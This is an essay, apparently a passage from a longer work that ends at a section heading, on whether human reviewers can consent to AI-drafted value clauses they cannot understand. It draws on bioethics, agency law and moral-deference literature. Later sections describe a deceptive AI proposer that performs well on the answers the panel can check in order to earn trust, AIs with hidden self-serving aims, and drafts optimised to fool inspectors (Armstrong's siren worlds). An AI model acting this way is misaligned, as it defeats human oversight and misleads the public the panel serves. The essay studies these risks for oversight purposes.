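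They test this with the case of Vincent, a patient whose doctor wants a sample of muscle from his arm. She asks whether she may insert a needle, meaning a gun needle, which is much wider than the kind used to draw blood. Vincent would have refused if he had looked at it. Whether he has consented depends on what each of them took the question to mean. If Vincent understood her to be asking about medical needles in general, he has consented to the gun needle, even if he did not know such needles existed. If he understood her to mean only a hypodermic needle, he has not consented to anything, because she was asking about the gun needle.

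Consent to something unfamiliar is therefore possible, as long as it belongs to a category that both people had in mind.

### An expert panel lowers its requirements

Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, gives some support to Millum and Bromwich. The study concerned biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for future research. A panel with expertise in several fields spent three rounds deciding which facts a donor must grasp for consent to be valid, and counted agreement by at least 70 percent as consensus. The researchers turned the list into a short quiz, checked its wording in about sixty interviews, and gave it to a national online sample of adults who had read either a traditional or a simplified consent form. Anyone who got a question wrong reread that part of the form and tried another question on the same topic. After this second attempt,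 about a third of the sample, weighted to represent English-speaking adults in the United States, still had not answered correctly on every topic.

The researchers then showed the panel how many people had failed each question and asked what should happen to those people. For several facts that the panel had called essential, more than 30 percent of members said that people who got them wrong should still be allowed to enrol. In follow-up interviews with about half the panel, one member said that they had "all kinda backed down." More than three quarters of those interviewed supported some threshold of understanding, but about half would still enrol people who fell below it, including roughly a third of those who wanted a threshold.

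Some panelists thought the explanation might be that researchers must disclose certain facts that donors need not understand. This is Millum and Bromwich's view, and it would make the panel's second thoughts reasonable. One panelist also suggested a limit similar to theirs, saying that researchers probably shouldn't stick a needle into someone who doesn't understand that this is going to happen.

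The panel may also have been lowering its standard to fit what people could understand. Many members defended a low threshold on the grounds that biobanks carry little risk and are overseen by committees, a defense that a panel voting on clause C could not use. But risk does not seem to fully explain their view. When the interviewers asked about a late-stage trial of a cancer drug, nearly everyone wanted participants to understand more, but most kept their earlier view about whether to turn away those who did not.

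Millum and Bromwich also think that it can be wrong to go ahead even when consent is valid. They imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an early trial of a brain implant. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so he may have given valid consent, but he probably hasn't taken in the serious risks. Millum and Bromwich say it would still be wrong to enrol him, because researchers have a separate duty to help people make good decisions, and this duty grows with the stakes. The stakes are very high for a draft that will govern public administration for a whole country. So even if the panel's consent to it were valid, the proposer might still have to keep explaining it before acting on the vote.

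### Dougherty's reply

Dougherty agrees with Millum and Bromwich that people must hear some facts they need not understand. He disagrees about why people must hear them, and he thinks Millum and Bromwich's view requires too little understanding.

Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian takes a short cut through the site and is injured. Whether the officials can say that this was her own choice depends on what they did beforehand, such as publicising the danger. Dougherty infers that someone who asks for consent has a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to choose, and cannot rely on a "yes" that results from breaching that duty. He thinks this duty covers cases that the idea of control does not. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because nobody reads them has failed her volunteers, but she is hardly controlling them. On this view, a proposer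 could invalidate a vote through carelessness as easily as through manipulation.

Consent can still be invalid when the person seeking it has done their best, however. A child cannot consent to an operation no matter how patiently the surgeon explains it, and a patient with a stranger's gun to his head cannot consent even if the surgeon cannot stop the stranger. Dougherty concludes that the person consenting must also be in a good enough position in absolute terms. This is why the trapped refugee's thumbs-up does not justify the medic's moving the refugee. Millum and Bromwich would apparently have to accept the thumbs-up, since the refugee understood the proposed action and the medic withheld nothing that could be communicated.

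The medic knows that the refugee is missing information, which separates this case from that of an equally ignorant volunteer in a trial with undiscovered risks, whose consent most people would accept. Dougherty compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knows that radioactivity is dangerous, with one who does it in 2000 without mentioning the danger. Only the later researcher breaches a duty to disclose. The requirement of a good enough position, as Dougherty words it, does not count against the earlier researcher either, because it applies when the person relying on consent knows that a poor position explains the other's choice. The researcher in 1900 does not know that the patient is missing anything.

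A proposer that could not foresee the effects of clause B would be a bit like the researcher in 1900, except that it would know its forecasts were incomplete. An honest proposer of clause C is in the medic's position. It tells the panel that the gloss is wrong in some important cases, so it knows that the panel is voting without understanding those cases.

Dougherty leaves some room for consent here. A patient who cannot grasp the side effects of an operation might still know that they are likely and minor, and can then take responsibility for not knowing more. Suppose the proposer could say that clause C will change about one decision in a thousand, and that no single change will cost anyone more than a week's income. The panel would know the rough size of the risk without knowing its nature, and might be able to accept it. But Dougherty does not think people can take responsibility for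 every kind of ignorance, and they cannot do so if they don't know how large the risks are or what the alternatives are.

### Consenting to a surprise

Dougherty also raises a puzzle for the modest requirement that people understand what they are consenting to. Taylor wants to surprise Cameron and asks permission first, without saying what the surprise will be. Cameron says yes, and seems to have consented to the surprise without knowing what it is. If that is possible, perhaps the panel could consent to clause C in the same way.

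The usual reply is that Cameron knows roughly what sort of thing is coming. If Taylor's surprise were a punch, Cameron could reasonably complain that this was not what they had agreed to. Similarly, someone who tells her friends to plan whatever they like for her birthday expects guests and a cake, or maybe a trip. She has not agreed to a tattoo, and she doesn't need to say so, because she and her friends have been to the same sorts of parties.

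Clause C has no such history, because the panel has never seen a system act on the value. The panel therefore has no ordinary cases from which to infer the limits, and the proposer cannot describe the unusual cases.

Dougherty then gives a harder version of the example, in which Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm, making the fingers contract, and Cameron had no idea this was possible. Cameron may seem to have consented even to this. A defender of the requirement can reply that Cameron did not, and that Taylor may do it only because Cameron wanted a new experience. Dougherty leans towards the defender's view, but finds the dispute "delicately balanced" and endorses the requirement only tentatively.

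The tendon is closer to clause C than the party is, because Cameron could not have imagined it. But it is brief and does no harm, so it falls within limits Cameron would have taken for granted. The panel cannot take such limits for granted, because a value specification helps determine what the system counts as a harm. A tacit rule against harmful surprises might therefore not exclude anything the panel would want excluded. The draft would need explicit limits in terms people already understand, such as no deaths, no detention and no loss of income above a stated amount. With those limits, clause C would look more like a surprise party, but there would also be much less room for whatever made it worth including.

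### Broad consent and consent to a method

A donor who gives blood to a biobank today cannot agree to a study that someone will design in fifteen years, and asking donors again for each new study is expensive and sometimes impossible. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, which is consent to a range of future uses under stated limits and oversight.

Since 2018, American federal rules have expressly allowed broad consent for storing identifiable data and tissue and using them in later research. Donors must receive a general description of the types of research, with enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover the studies researchers carry out. The form must also describe the material, who might use it and for how long, which may be indefinitely. If donors will not receive details of particular studies, the form must warn them of this and that they might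 have refused some of those studies if asked.

One defense of broad consent is that donors approve a system of governance rather than each study. In such a system, for example, a committee reviews proposals, rules restrict who gets access, and donors can usually withdraw. Lensink, Boers and colleagues (2019) discuss this idea in *Understanding (in) Consent for Governance*, a commentary on Beskow and Weinfurt's paper.

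Many donors do not understand governance very well, though it may be easier to understand than genetics. *Secondary research use of personal medical data* reports surveys of 254 German patients in 2016 and 5,258 Dutch patients in 2019. Only 32 percent of the Germans and 59 percent of the Dutch correctly answered a question about whether outside researchers could use their material. About 46 percent of the Germans and 54 percent of the Dutch were right about the scientific scope of its use. Members of Colombian ethics committees interviewed for *A blank check or a global public good?* worried that researchers might exploit such misunderstandings to secure a wide range of future uses.

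The panel might similarly consent to the method that produced the values. Suppose the proposer had arrived at clause C by working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, as in coherent extrapolated volition. The reviewers could approve that method and accept clause C without understanding the clause itself.

Approving a method for selecting values would partly answer the strict view's objection that the proposer, not the panel, chooses between two values that fit the same gloss. If the panel had approved a method that selects one of them, and someone could verify that the proposer had followed it, the choice would no longer be the proposer's alone. The reviewers would have to know whose wishes the method starts from and how it changes them. "Thought better" could mean correcting mistakes in arithmetic or replacing most of a person's moral beliefs, and someone might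 happily agree to the first and be appalled by the second. The reviewers would also have to know which results the method rules out, who can check it, and how it handles conflicts between people's improved wishes.

Reviewers would also need a warning, like the one in the American rule, that the method may produce values they cannot understand and would reject if they understood them. A panel that expected a tidier version of its own morality would not reasonably expect its consent to cover clause C.

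The comparison with biobanks is still weaker than it looks, because a biobank's committee can understand each study before approving it, and can refuse. With clause C, the method has already produced its result, and no committee has anything to compare it with. The reviewers could try the method on questions where they can judge the answers, such as the awkward cases under clause A. Good answers would be some evidence that the method works, but would not show that it works on questions that human concepts don't cover.

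### The minimal test applied to the draft

Clause A passes easily because the reviewers know that they are voting, how to vote no, and what it means to forbid a system from deceiving its users.

Clause B also passes, and this is where the view differs most clearly from the strict one. The reviewers understand that they are permitting the system to weigh people by date of birth when it makes public decisions. They also know that such decisions close some hospitals and build others, and they do not need to know which ones. But the proposer would have to disclose the important effects it could foresee, including the growing weight of future people. Omitting these could invalidate the vote, even though a reviewer might have calculated some of them. On Dougherty's account, the panel would also have to understand the main risks and alternatives, so clause B would pass only if the proposer could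 explain the overall shift in spending and the panel understood it.

Clause C passes only on a generous reading of "what she is consenting to". Suppose the reviewers think they are approving the value described in the gloss, while the proposer means the value the system will actually act on. Then they are like Vincent when he pictures a hypodermic and his doctor means a gun needle, and they have not consented to the clause at all. But if the proposer's warning leads them to vote for "some value that this gloss roughly describes", or for "whatever the method produced", both sides have the same broad category in mind, and the actual value falls within it.

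Vincent's ignorance was milder than the reviewers', though. He had never heard of a gun needle, but he could recognise one on sight as a medical needle, and he knew what it would mean to have one in his arm. The reviewers could watch the system act on clause C for years without being able to tell whether it was acting on the value they approved. Since Millum and Bromwich want a person to understand what she is permitting others to do, they probably should not accept the generous reading unless the draft also sets limits, in terms the panel understands, on what the system may do. The panel could then consent to those actions, much as a car's owner can lend it for an hour without knowing what the trip is for.

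## The view that approval is deference to a trusted agent

On the third view, a panel that approves clause C defers to the proposer, much as a patient might defer to her doctor. Suppose she has to choose between surgery and radiation for a tumour, and after ten minutes of survival rates and side effects she says, "You decide, doctor." She hasn't understood the choice and doesn't pretend to, but few people would say the doctor wrongs her by choosing. On this view, what matters is whether the panel has good reason to trust the proposer and whether it may hand over this decision.

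### When a patient may leave the decision to someone else

In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court said that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks not to hear them. The usual justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that informed consent is a patient's right and not her duty. If the right exists to serve her autonomy, she should be able to choose to waive it.

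A patient who declines the details of a procedure still has to know something about it. In 2008 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, told doctors to respect such a patient's wishes as far as possible, but still to give her basic information, such as what the procedure was for, whether it was invasive, how much it might hurt and whether it carried serious risks. She also has to realise that the decision is hers, because otherwise she isn't waiving anything.

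Bioethicists are warier of broader waivers, and usually disapprove of a patient letting her doctor decide everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a waiver that the patient can revoke at any time as fairly easy to accept. Permanent waivers are harder to accept because some rights may be inalienable, such as the right not to be enrolled in a trial that one can never leave. Similarly, citizens leave many decisions to their representatives but cannot permanently give up the right to vote.

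The cancer patient can count on her doctor to pick a treatment that other doctors would recognise, and she can change her mind before the operation. The reviewers of clause C don't know what range of values the proposer might have chosen from, and they may never get another chance to decide. They would also be giving up other people's say as well as their own. A waiver might be more acceptable if clause C lapsed after two years unless a new panel renewed it, provided the system really would stop acting on it.

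### The trust inside ordinary consent

Patients who read every page of a consent form also defer to someone. Onora O'Neill argues in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) that informed consent cannot replace trust, because it depends on trust. If Spence had told Canterbury about the one percent risk of paralysis, Canterbury would have had to take his word for it, because he could not have checked the figure himself. O'Neill thinks consent procedures are useful partly because they give patients some assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. This helps patients trust the right people, which is a better aim than getting them to trust doctors more.

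The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to the view that consent is required only because of its effect on public trust. A doctor who secretly treats a patient without consent does wrong even if the public could never find out. He also wrongs that patient, not the future patients who would suffer if trust declined. Both objections seem right, but they don't refute O'Neill's point that consent depends on trust, because consent can rely on trust even if protecting trust isn't its purpose.

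The panel would defer to some extent on every clause. With clause A, the reviewers rely on the proposer's word that the system will act on the sentence they have read. With clause B, they also rely on the proposer's forecasts. They would have to take almost everything about clause C on trust, so they would need correspondingly good evidence that the proposer is trustworthy.

### What ratification means in the law of agency

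Courts have long dealt with people who approve acts done in their name by others without knowing the details. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. If the agent exceeds her authority, the principal can ratify the act afterwards, and the law then treats it as if he had authorized it in advance.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes American agency law, and courts often follow it. Under section 4.06, a principal who ratifies an agent's act without knowing the material facts is bound if he knew that he lacked them, but not if he was unaware of it. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) repeats an illustration from the comments to that section. An agent acquires a chandelier, and the principal approves without inspecting it, although he knows that it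 came out of an old building. The principal has taken the risk that it needs expensive rewiring.

In *Kristensen*, Flemming Kristensen received an unsolicited text message offering loans of up to $5,000. He sued three lenders and two marketing companies, arguing that they had ratified the unlawful texts by accepting the benefits without looking into how the sender operated. Only one of the companies, Click Media, had hired the sender, and their contract required the sender to obey the law on such messages. The Ninth Circuit held that Click Media had not ratified the texts, because it didn't know they were unlawful and marketing by text is too common to make a reasonable person investigate.

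A panel that approves clause C after an honest warning is like the chandelier's buyer, because it knows that the gloss is wrong in some important cases. If the proposer had concealed this, the panel would be more like Click Media, and its approval would not bind it. An honest proposer therefore gets a more binding approval than a dishonest one, which seems right. But a proposer might try to shift every risk onto the panel with a vague enough warning.

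Some statements of the rule would not allow it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, calls for a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, writes in *Ratification* that open-ended assent is ineffective. Her example is a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund the state bar keeps for such cases, and the other driver's insurer argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. The court did not find a clear ratification, because nothing in the paperwork indicated that taking the fund's money would have that effect. A vote for "whatever the method produced" could fail for a similar reason, since it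 does not specify what the panel is accepting.

The chandelier comparison makes the panel's position look better than it is. The buyer could have sent an electrician to inspect the chandelier, and the worst he faces is a bill, while the panel has nobody to send. Ratification doctrine also determines which party to a transaction bears a loss, but a panel that "took the risk" of clause C would be taking it mostly on behalf of people who had no part in the decision.

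Agency also leaves control with the principal, who under the Restatement can normally revoke an agent's authority even after promising not to. The main exception is a power that someone holds to protect their own interest or a third party's, such as a lender's power to sell the collateral. A system whose values nobody could withdraw would resemble the lender more than the agent. The claim that it held its power for the benefit of future generations would be an argument for overriding the panel's wishes, and would make the panel's trust largely irrelevant.

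### Deferring about right and wrong

Most of these cases involve deference about facts, such as survival rates or wiring. In a thesis on moral testimony, Covaci (2019) contrasts a student who takes a professor's word about physics with someone who comes to believe that capital punishment is wrong because a reliable moral expert says so. Only the second seems odd. Philosophers call it pure moral deference when one person relies on another's moral judgment itself, not just on the other's better knowledge of the facts.

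Clause B mostly calls for the ordinary kind of deference. Reviewers can decide for themselves whether a person born a century from now should count half as much as a person alive today, and they need the proposer mainly to tell them how the clause would affect hospitals and sea walls. With clause C, they would be deferring about the value itself.

Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but there is no comparable independent check on moral judgments. To find out whether somebody makes good moral judgments, I would have to compare her verdicts with mine, and so rely on my own judgment.

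Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that deferring to even a perfectly reliable adviser doesn't provide moral understanding. She describes Eleanor, who decides that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend tells her so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding, which for Hills includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. For example, she might not know what to think about wearing leather shoes. The reviewers of clause C would be worse off than Eleanor, because she understands the claim she accepts and they would not.

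Paulina Sliwa replies in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that moral advice is an ordinary part of life. People ask a friend whether they are being unfair to a sibling, often because they suspect that self-interest or anger has biased their judgment, and it can be sensible to take the friend's advice.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch says that he tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, whereas a friend of his judges them more reliably. Enoch thinks he should defer to the friend because doing so lowers his risk of wronging someone. If he insisted on deciding for himself for the sake of his own moral understanding, other people would suffer for his mistakes.

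This is a good answer to Hills in the panel's case, because the reviewers act for the public, which has more interest in a correct decision than in the reviewers' moral development. But it doesn't answer McGrath. Enoch can tell that his friend is reliable because he eventually comes to agree with the friend, and the reviewers will never reach that point with clause C. They might defer to a proposer whose judgments on other questions they had later come to accept, but that works only if success on those questions is evidence of reliability on clause C.

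### Google Morals and its successors

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines a service called Google Morals that gives the correct answer to any moral question a user types in. He stipulates that the service is reliable, so McGrath's problem doesn't arise, but he still thinks there is something wrong with relying on it. A diner who refuses a steak because the service told her to has done the right thing, but her belief has little connection to her feelings about animals or to the rest of her character. Her refusal doesn't show the virtue it would show in someone who cared about animals.

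That worry probably matters more to the diner than to a panel, whose job is to choose values for a system. The panel's difficulty is knowing whether the answers are right, which Howell could stipulate.

The more recent *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) considers real AI systems and accepts that some may qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" because they have proved reliable. Lange prefers that a user weigh such a system's output alongside her own reasons, rather than let it replace them, as another view holds. Weighing it helps her keep her own expertise and gives human oversight a role.

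The advice is easy to follow on clause A. A reviewer who feels strongly that doctors may sometimes withhold a prognosis can weigh that conviction against the proposer's recommendation. On clause C, she has hardly anything of her own to weigh. She might find it suspicious that no human has ever felt the lack of the value, or note that the gloss sounds attractive, but neither helps her much, so for her Lange's view differs little in practice from the one he rejects.

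*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) makes a different objection to leaving decisions to AI, one that would apply even if the AI were always right. It argues that where someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if human experts agree with the machine's answer. Reviewers who voted for clause C would own it only in the sense that their names were on it. A reviewer could take responsibility for having trusted the proposer, but it is hard to see how she could take moral responsibility for a value she couldn't distinguish from similar ones.

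### Expertise and the appearance of it

Many people already find AI moral advice impressive. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4, without saying which was which. Participants rated the model's answers higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. They then identified the source more often than chance would predict, so they had not simply mistaken the machine for a person.

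In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from a later model, GPT-4o, and from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o and the earlier model, and would probably do better still.

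The word "perceived" in that title is important because the two experiments measured something like reputation. They had no answer key for marking Appiah or the model. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes an expert, who has a substantial body of true beliefs in some field and the skill to answer new questions correctly, from a reputational expert, whom many people believe to be an expert.

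Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert" that includes people who know the evidence and the competing opinions thoroughly but may be wrong about the main question. A language model could accurately describe every published argument about eating meat and still reach the wrong conclusion, and its advice would probably sound thoughtful whether the conclusion was right or wrong.

In experiments with everyday dilemmas, people seem to decide whether to accept each piece of a chatbot's moral advice without considering the chatbot's track record. Good reasons persuade them no more than a verdict given without reasons, although bad reasons can make them less likely to accept the advice. A panel that behaved like this would ignore the proposer's track record, which may be its best evidence about the proposer.

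### How a novice can choose among experts

Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably prefer one expert to another when they disagree and she cannot use her own opinion on the subject. The philosopher John Hardwig had described laypeople's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman is more hopeful, and discusses five kinds of evidence the layperson might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

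A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but she can sometimes judge how the expert performs in a debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves hers unanswered, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because practised debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Fluency is even weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model, which is fluent about nearly everything. The panel could still learn something by having a second system argue against the draft, provided that the second system argued as strongly as it could.

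Agreement among advisers is easy to overrate. A guru's thousand followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how far evidence should shift the odds of a claim. A second adviser's agreement shifts the odds further only if that adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

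Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposer endorses 90 percent of good clauses and 30 percent of bad ones. If a reviewer starts at even odds that a clause is good, the proposer's endorsement should move her to three to one, or 75 percent confidence. Endorsement from a second, equally accurate system whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's should move her to nine to one, or 90 percent. But if the second system comes from the same base model, and endorses 98 percent of the good clauses the proposer endorses and 90 percent of the bad ones, its endorsement should raise her confidence only to about 77 percent.

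Systems from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and been trained to please similar raters. Even among human advisers, Goldman would not automatically side with the larger number, and he says he would trust evolutionary scientists over a larger group of creationists. For clause C, agreement between two systems that were built quite differently and reached the same value separately would count for more than agreement among fifty copies of one of them. The panel would have to rely on engineers to say how different the two systems were. It would also need a way to establish that the two values were the same, when the only description anyone can read is the gloss.

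Credentials give reviewers little additional reason to trust the agent proposing the values. Goldman treats a degree as a sign that established experts agree with the person they certified, so it is only as reliable as those experts' own expertise. Engineers can certify that the agent passed certain tests, but nobody has the expertise to certify its judgment about values that humans can't understand.

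Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The panel could find out who owns the proposer and who would profit from the draft. It would have much more trouble finding out whether training had given the proposer aims of its own, such as a preference for clauses that leave the system free to do as it likes. A bias shared by every available system would be worse, because none of them would report it.

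Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but the agent must act in good faith and disclose every material fact that it knows or should know, except those the principal has indicated he does not want. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A proposer that drafts values for itself or its successor is close to self-dealing, so even a panel willing to waive the details would presumably want to know what the proposer stood to gain.

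Track record may be the best evidence of the five, but a novice doesn't seem able to check an expert's past answers. Goldman replies that a question can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and easy at another. In 2001, no ordinary person could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repair has made the room cool again. If an adviser keeps getting such questions right, and they are too hard to guess, the novice can infer that the adviser has some special knowledge that the novice lacks.

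Much of clause B can eventually be checked against what happens. If the proposer forecasts that the clause will close forty hospitals within ten years, the public can count the closures. That count would test the forecast, but not the weight given to future people. Clause C seems impossible to check this way, because reviewers will never learn from the system's behavior under it whether the value was worth protecting.

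### The proposer as its own referee

This is harder because the proposer advises the panel on whether to accept its own draft. If the reviewers trust the draft because the proposer vouches for it, and trust the proposer because it vouches for itself, they have no evidence that the draft is good. A mistaken or dishonest proposer would give the same assurance. The assurance is therefore about equally likely whether clause C is good or bad, and should leave the reviewers' odds unchanged.

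The circle can be escaped. Patients can reasonably trust surgeons who recommend surgery because other doctors and earlier operations provide evidence that doesn't come from the surgeon. For an AI, similar evidence could come from independent systems, with the reservations above about how independent they are, and from its earlier judgments that people have been able to check.

To collect them, the panel might have the proposer seal its verdicts on a hundred hard cases about deception under clause A before the reviewers discuss the cases. The reviewers then argue the cases through for months and unseal the verdicts. If the verdicts often match the reviewers' final conclusions but not their initial ones, the reviewers have roughly the evidence that Enoch has about his friend. They must deliberate without the proposer, because otherwise they could mistake its persuasiveness for good judgment.

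McGrath could say that the reviewers are still judging the proposer by their own moral judgment. They are, but they reach that judgment after months of work, and the exercise shows whether the proposer can predict it. This is useful to know about an adviser, at least for people who think their considered views are usually better than their first ones.

If the verdicts match in all hundred cases and the cases are a fair sample, the reviewers can be 95 percent confident that the proposer would disagree with them on fewer than about 3 percent of similar cases. But as with the tests of a method for choosing values, success on clause A might not carry over to clause C. A surgeon with a perfect record on knees is probably more careful than average, so one might trust her a little more with a spine. How much more depends on what the two operations have in common, and nobody can say what deception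 and clause C have in common.

A deceptive proposer could also tell which of its answers the panel was able to check. It would have every reason to do well on those, so that the panel would trust it on the rest.

### Believing the proposer and authorizing it

If the sealed verdicts matched, rival systems agreed, and there was no sign of a conflict of interest, the reviewers might have a fairly good reason to believe that clause C was worth adopting. But believing this is not the same as permitting it, since a patient can be quite sure that her surgeon is right about an operation and still refuse it.

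The reviewers' belief does not by itself give permission, and the most natural way for them to give it is a delegation of the kind that Faden and Beauchamp allow. The ballot could include a separate question on whether they leave the choice of clause C to the proposer. They could answer it without understanding the value at all, but they would need to know that they are handing over the choice, what evidence they have for trusting the proposer, what the proposer may not do with the choice, and how to take it back. People can understand most of these things, so a delegation could perhaps be valid where consent to the clause itself could not. If nobody could take the choice back, the permission would look much more like the permanent waivers that bioethicists distrust.

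Delegation also makes the reviewers answerable for their choice of adviser, which they could defend by pointing to the tests the proposer had passed, but they could not defend clause C itself. Other citizens may have had no part in those tests and may see no reason to share the reviewers' trust. If one of them asked a reviewer why the system had turned down her pension under clause C, the reviewer could tell her only that the proposer had recommended the clause and had usually been right before.

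## The view that approval is an empty formality

On the fourth view, the panel's vote makes no difference, because reviewers who can't tell a good version of clause C from a bad one will approve both about equally often. This could be true even if nobody lied to them or pressured them.

Such a vote can provide very little evidence that a draft is good. Suppose, using invented figures, that a proposer submits 200 drafts, half of them good and half bad, and that the reviewers approve 95 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the bad ones. They approve 185 drafts, of which 95 are good. A citizen who hears that a draft has passed should be about 51 percent confident that it is good, up from 50 percent without any panel. If the reviewers approved only 20 percent of the bad drafts, 95 of the 115 approved drafts would be good, and her confidence should rise to about 83 percent.

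Both panels treat good drafts the same way, so the whole difference comes from how often they reject bad ones. For clause A, the organisers could measure this by slipping in deliberately flawed drafts, such as a ban on deceiving users that leaves the system free to deceive their families. They couldn't do the same for clause C, because nobody except perhaps the proposer knows which versions of it are bad.

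### Armstrong's dilemma

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about AI systems that ask people what they want. He was responding to Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, who thought an AI would not have to work out for itself how human values extend to new situations. As Armstrong reports Shah's position, the AI only needs to be "well-motivated" and to ask people. It would explain the options and their consequences, and if people's answers depended on how it phrased a question, it would ask them how they wanted to be asked. Armstrong thought this approach was potentially powerful and compared it to a scaled-up version of informed consent.

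His objection is that people's safety depends on the AI's motives, and asking for their consent adds very little. A superintelligent AI that wished people harm would use all its ingenuity to undermine the spirit of the procedure, so having to ask would only slow it down. An AI that cared only about following the procedure would be no better, since it might fill the universe with imitation humans who gave it feedback forever. An aligned AI would easily obtain informed consent.

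Armstrong also thinks an AI must know much about human values before it can ask good questions. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a lot if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall.

A commenter replied that people manage this all the time. Alice can help Bob, and ask him sensible questions, without knowing what he would want after ideal reflection. She could probably even help an alien, making some mistakes but no catastrophic ones, unless its values were so odd that, say, speaking a certain word was the worst thing that could happen. Armstrong doubted this, because Alice would project human assumptions onto the alien unless she understood how it thought. The reply was that she should first learn how it thinks, and be very conservative until she has.

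That seems right for most of the help people want from an AI, though it is less reassuring for clause C. Alice can learn about the alien by watching what it does when it gains or loses something it cares about, but no human has ever knowingly gained or lost what clause C protects.

The dilemma also leaves out many proposers. A well-meaning proposer can make mistakes, and reviewers who understand a draft can correct them. If clause A forced the system to read a prognosis to a patient who had asked not to hear it, the panel would probably notice, and the proposer would be glad to know. Some hostile proposers could also be too weak to fool a panel every time, whereas Armstrong was writing about superintelligent ones. He still suggested combining feedback with other ways of learning people's values, so that each might improve the other. His argument is strongest for clause C, because the reviewers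 cannot correct an honest mistake in it and even a clumsy deception might get past them.

A defender of consent could object that even a surgeon with excellent motives needs the patient's permission. That is fair for patients, but it helps the panel only if the reviewers' willingness to refuse depends on what the draft contains.

### Searching for the draft that looks best

In an earlier essay, Armstrong imagined an evil AI that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes into existence. The AI would try to design what he called a siren world, which seems irresistible but has terrible features hidden where the inspectors will never find them.

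Looking harder might not help. The siren world that Armstrong thought he might fall for seems complicated and wrong at first, but slightly intriguing. As he studies it, it confirms his half-formed ideas about what makes a life worthwhile and resolves each doubt he raises. The longer he looks, the more he feels he understands his own values.

Armstrong then argues that the problem can arise without an evil AI. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them, so a search for the possible world that inspectors like best could find one. The search could also find what he calls marketing worlds, which have no hidden evil but are good at impressing inspectors and may be bad at everything else. A world where people spend all day announcing how happy they are might look better to an inspector than a really good world, where people wouldn't do that.

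Equally skilled reviewers can approve a good draft or a bad one depending on how many drafts the proposer searches through. Suppose that one possible draft in a thousand is good, and that reviewers nearly always recognise the good ones. Their only weakness is that one draft in a billion is bad but looks better to them than any good draft. If the proposer generates ten thousand drafts and submits the best-looking one, it will almost certainly be good, since the chance that any of them is one of these misleading drafts is about one in a hundred thousand. If it generates ten billion, at least one misleading draft will almost certainly be among them, and the proposer will submit that one to the panel.

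A panel's record with ordinary drafts is therefore a poor guide to how it will judge drafts that a proposer has selected for their appeal. It might catch 80 percent of the bad drafts that a careless committee writes but none of those that a capable AI has picked from ten billion candidates. Repeated submission has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If each new version of a bad draft has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, a proposer that submits ten versions has about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one through.

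Armstrong's suggested remedies all involve searching less hard. He proposed choosing at random among the worlds that inspectors find acceptable, taking the first acceptable one, or limiting the search to the results of a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give only about 33 million possible worlds. Armstrong thought these were unlikely to include a siren or marketing world, as long as none of the choices was to switch on an AI that was itself trying to impress the inspectors. But a search that is too small may find nothing good.

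For a panel, the natural equivalent is a rule that the proposer must settle its draft without considering how the reviewers will react, and may submit it only once. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an AI trained on human approval might write appealing drafts without deliberately searching for them.

### Influence without intent

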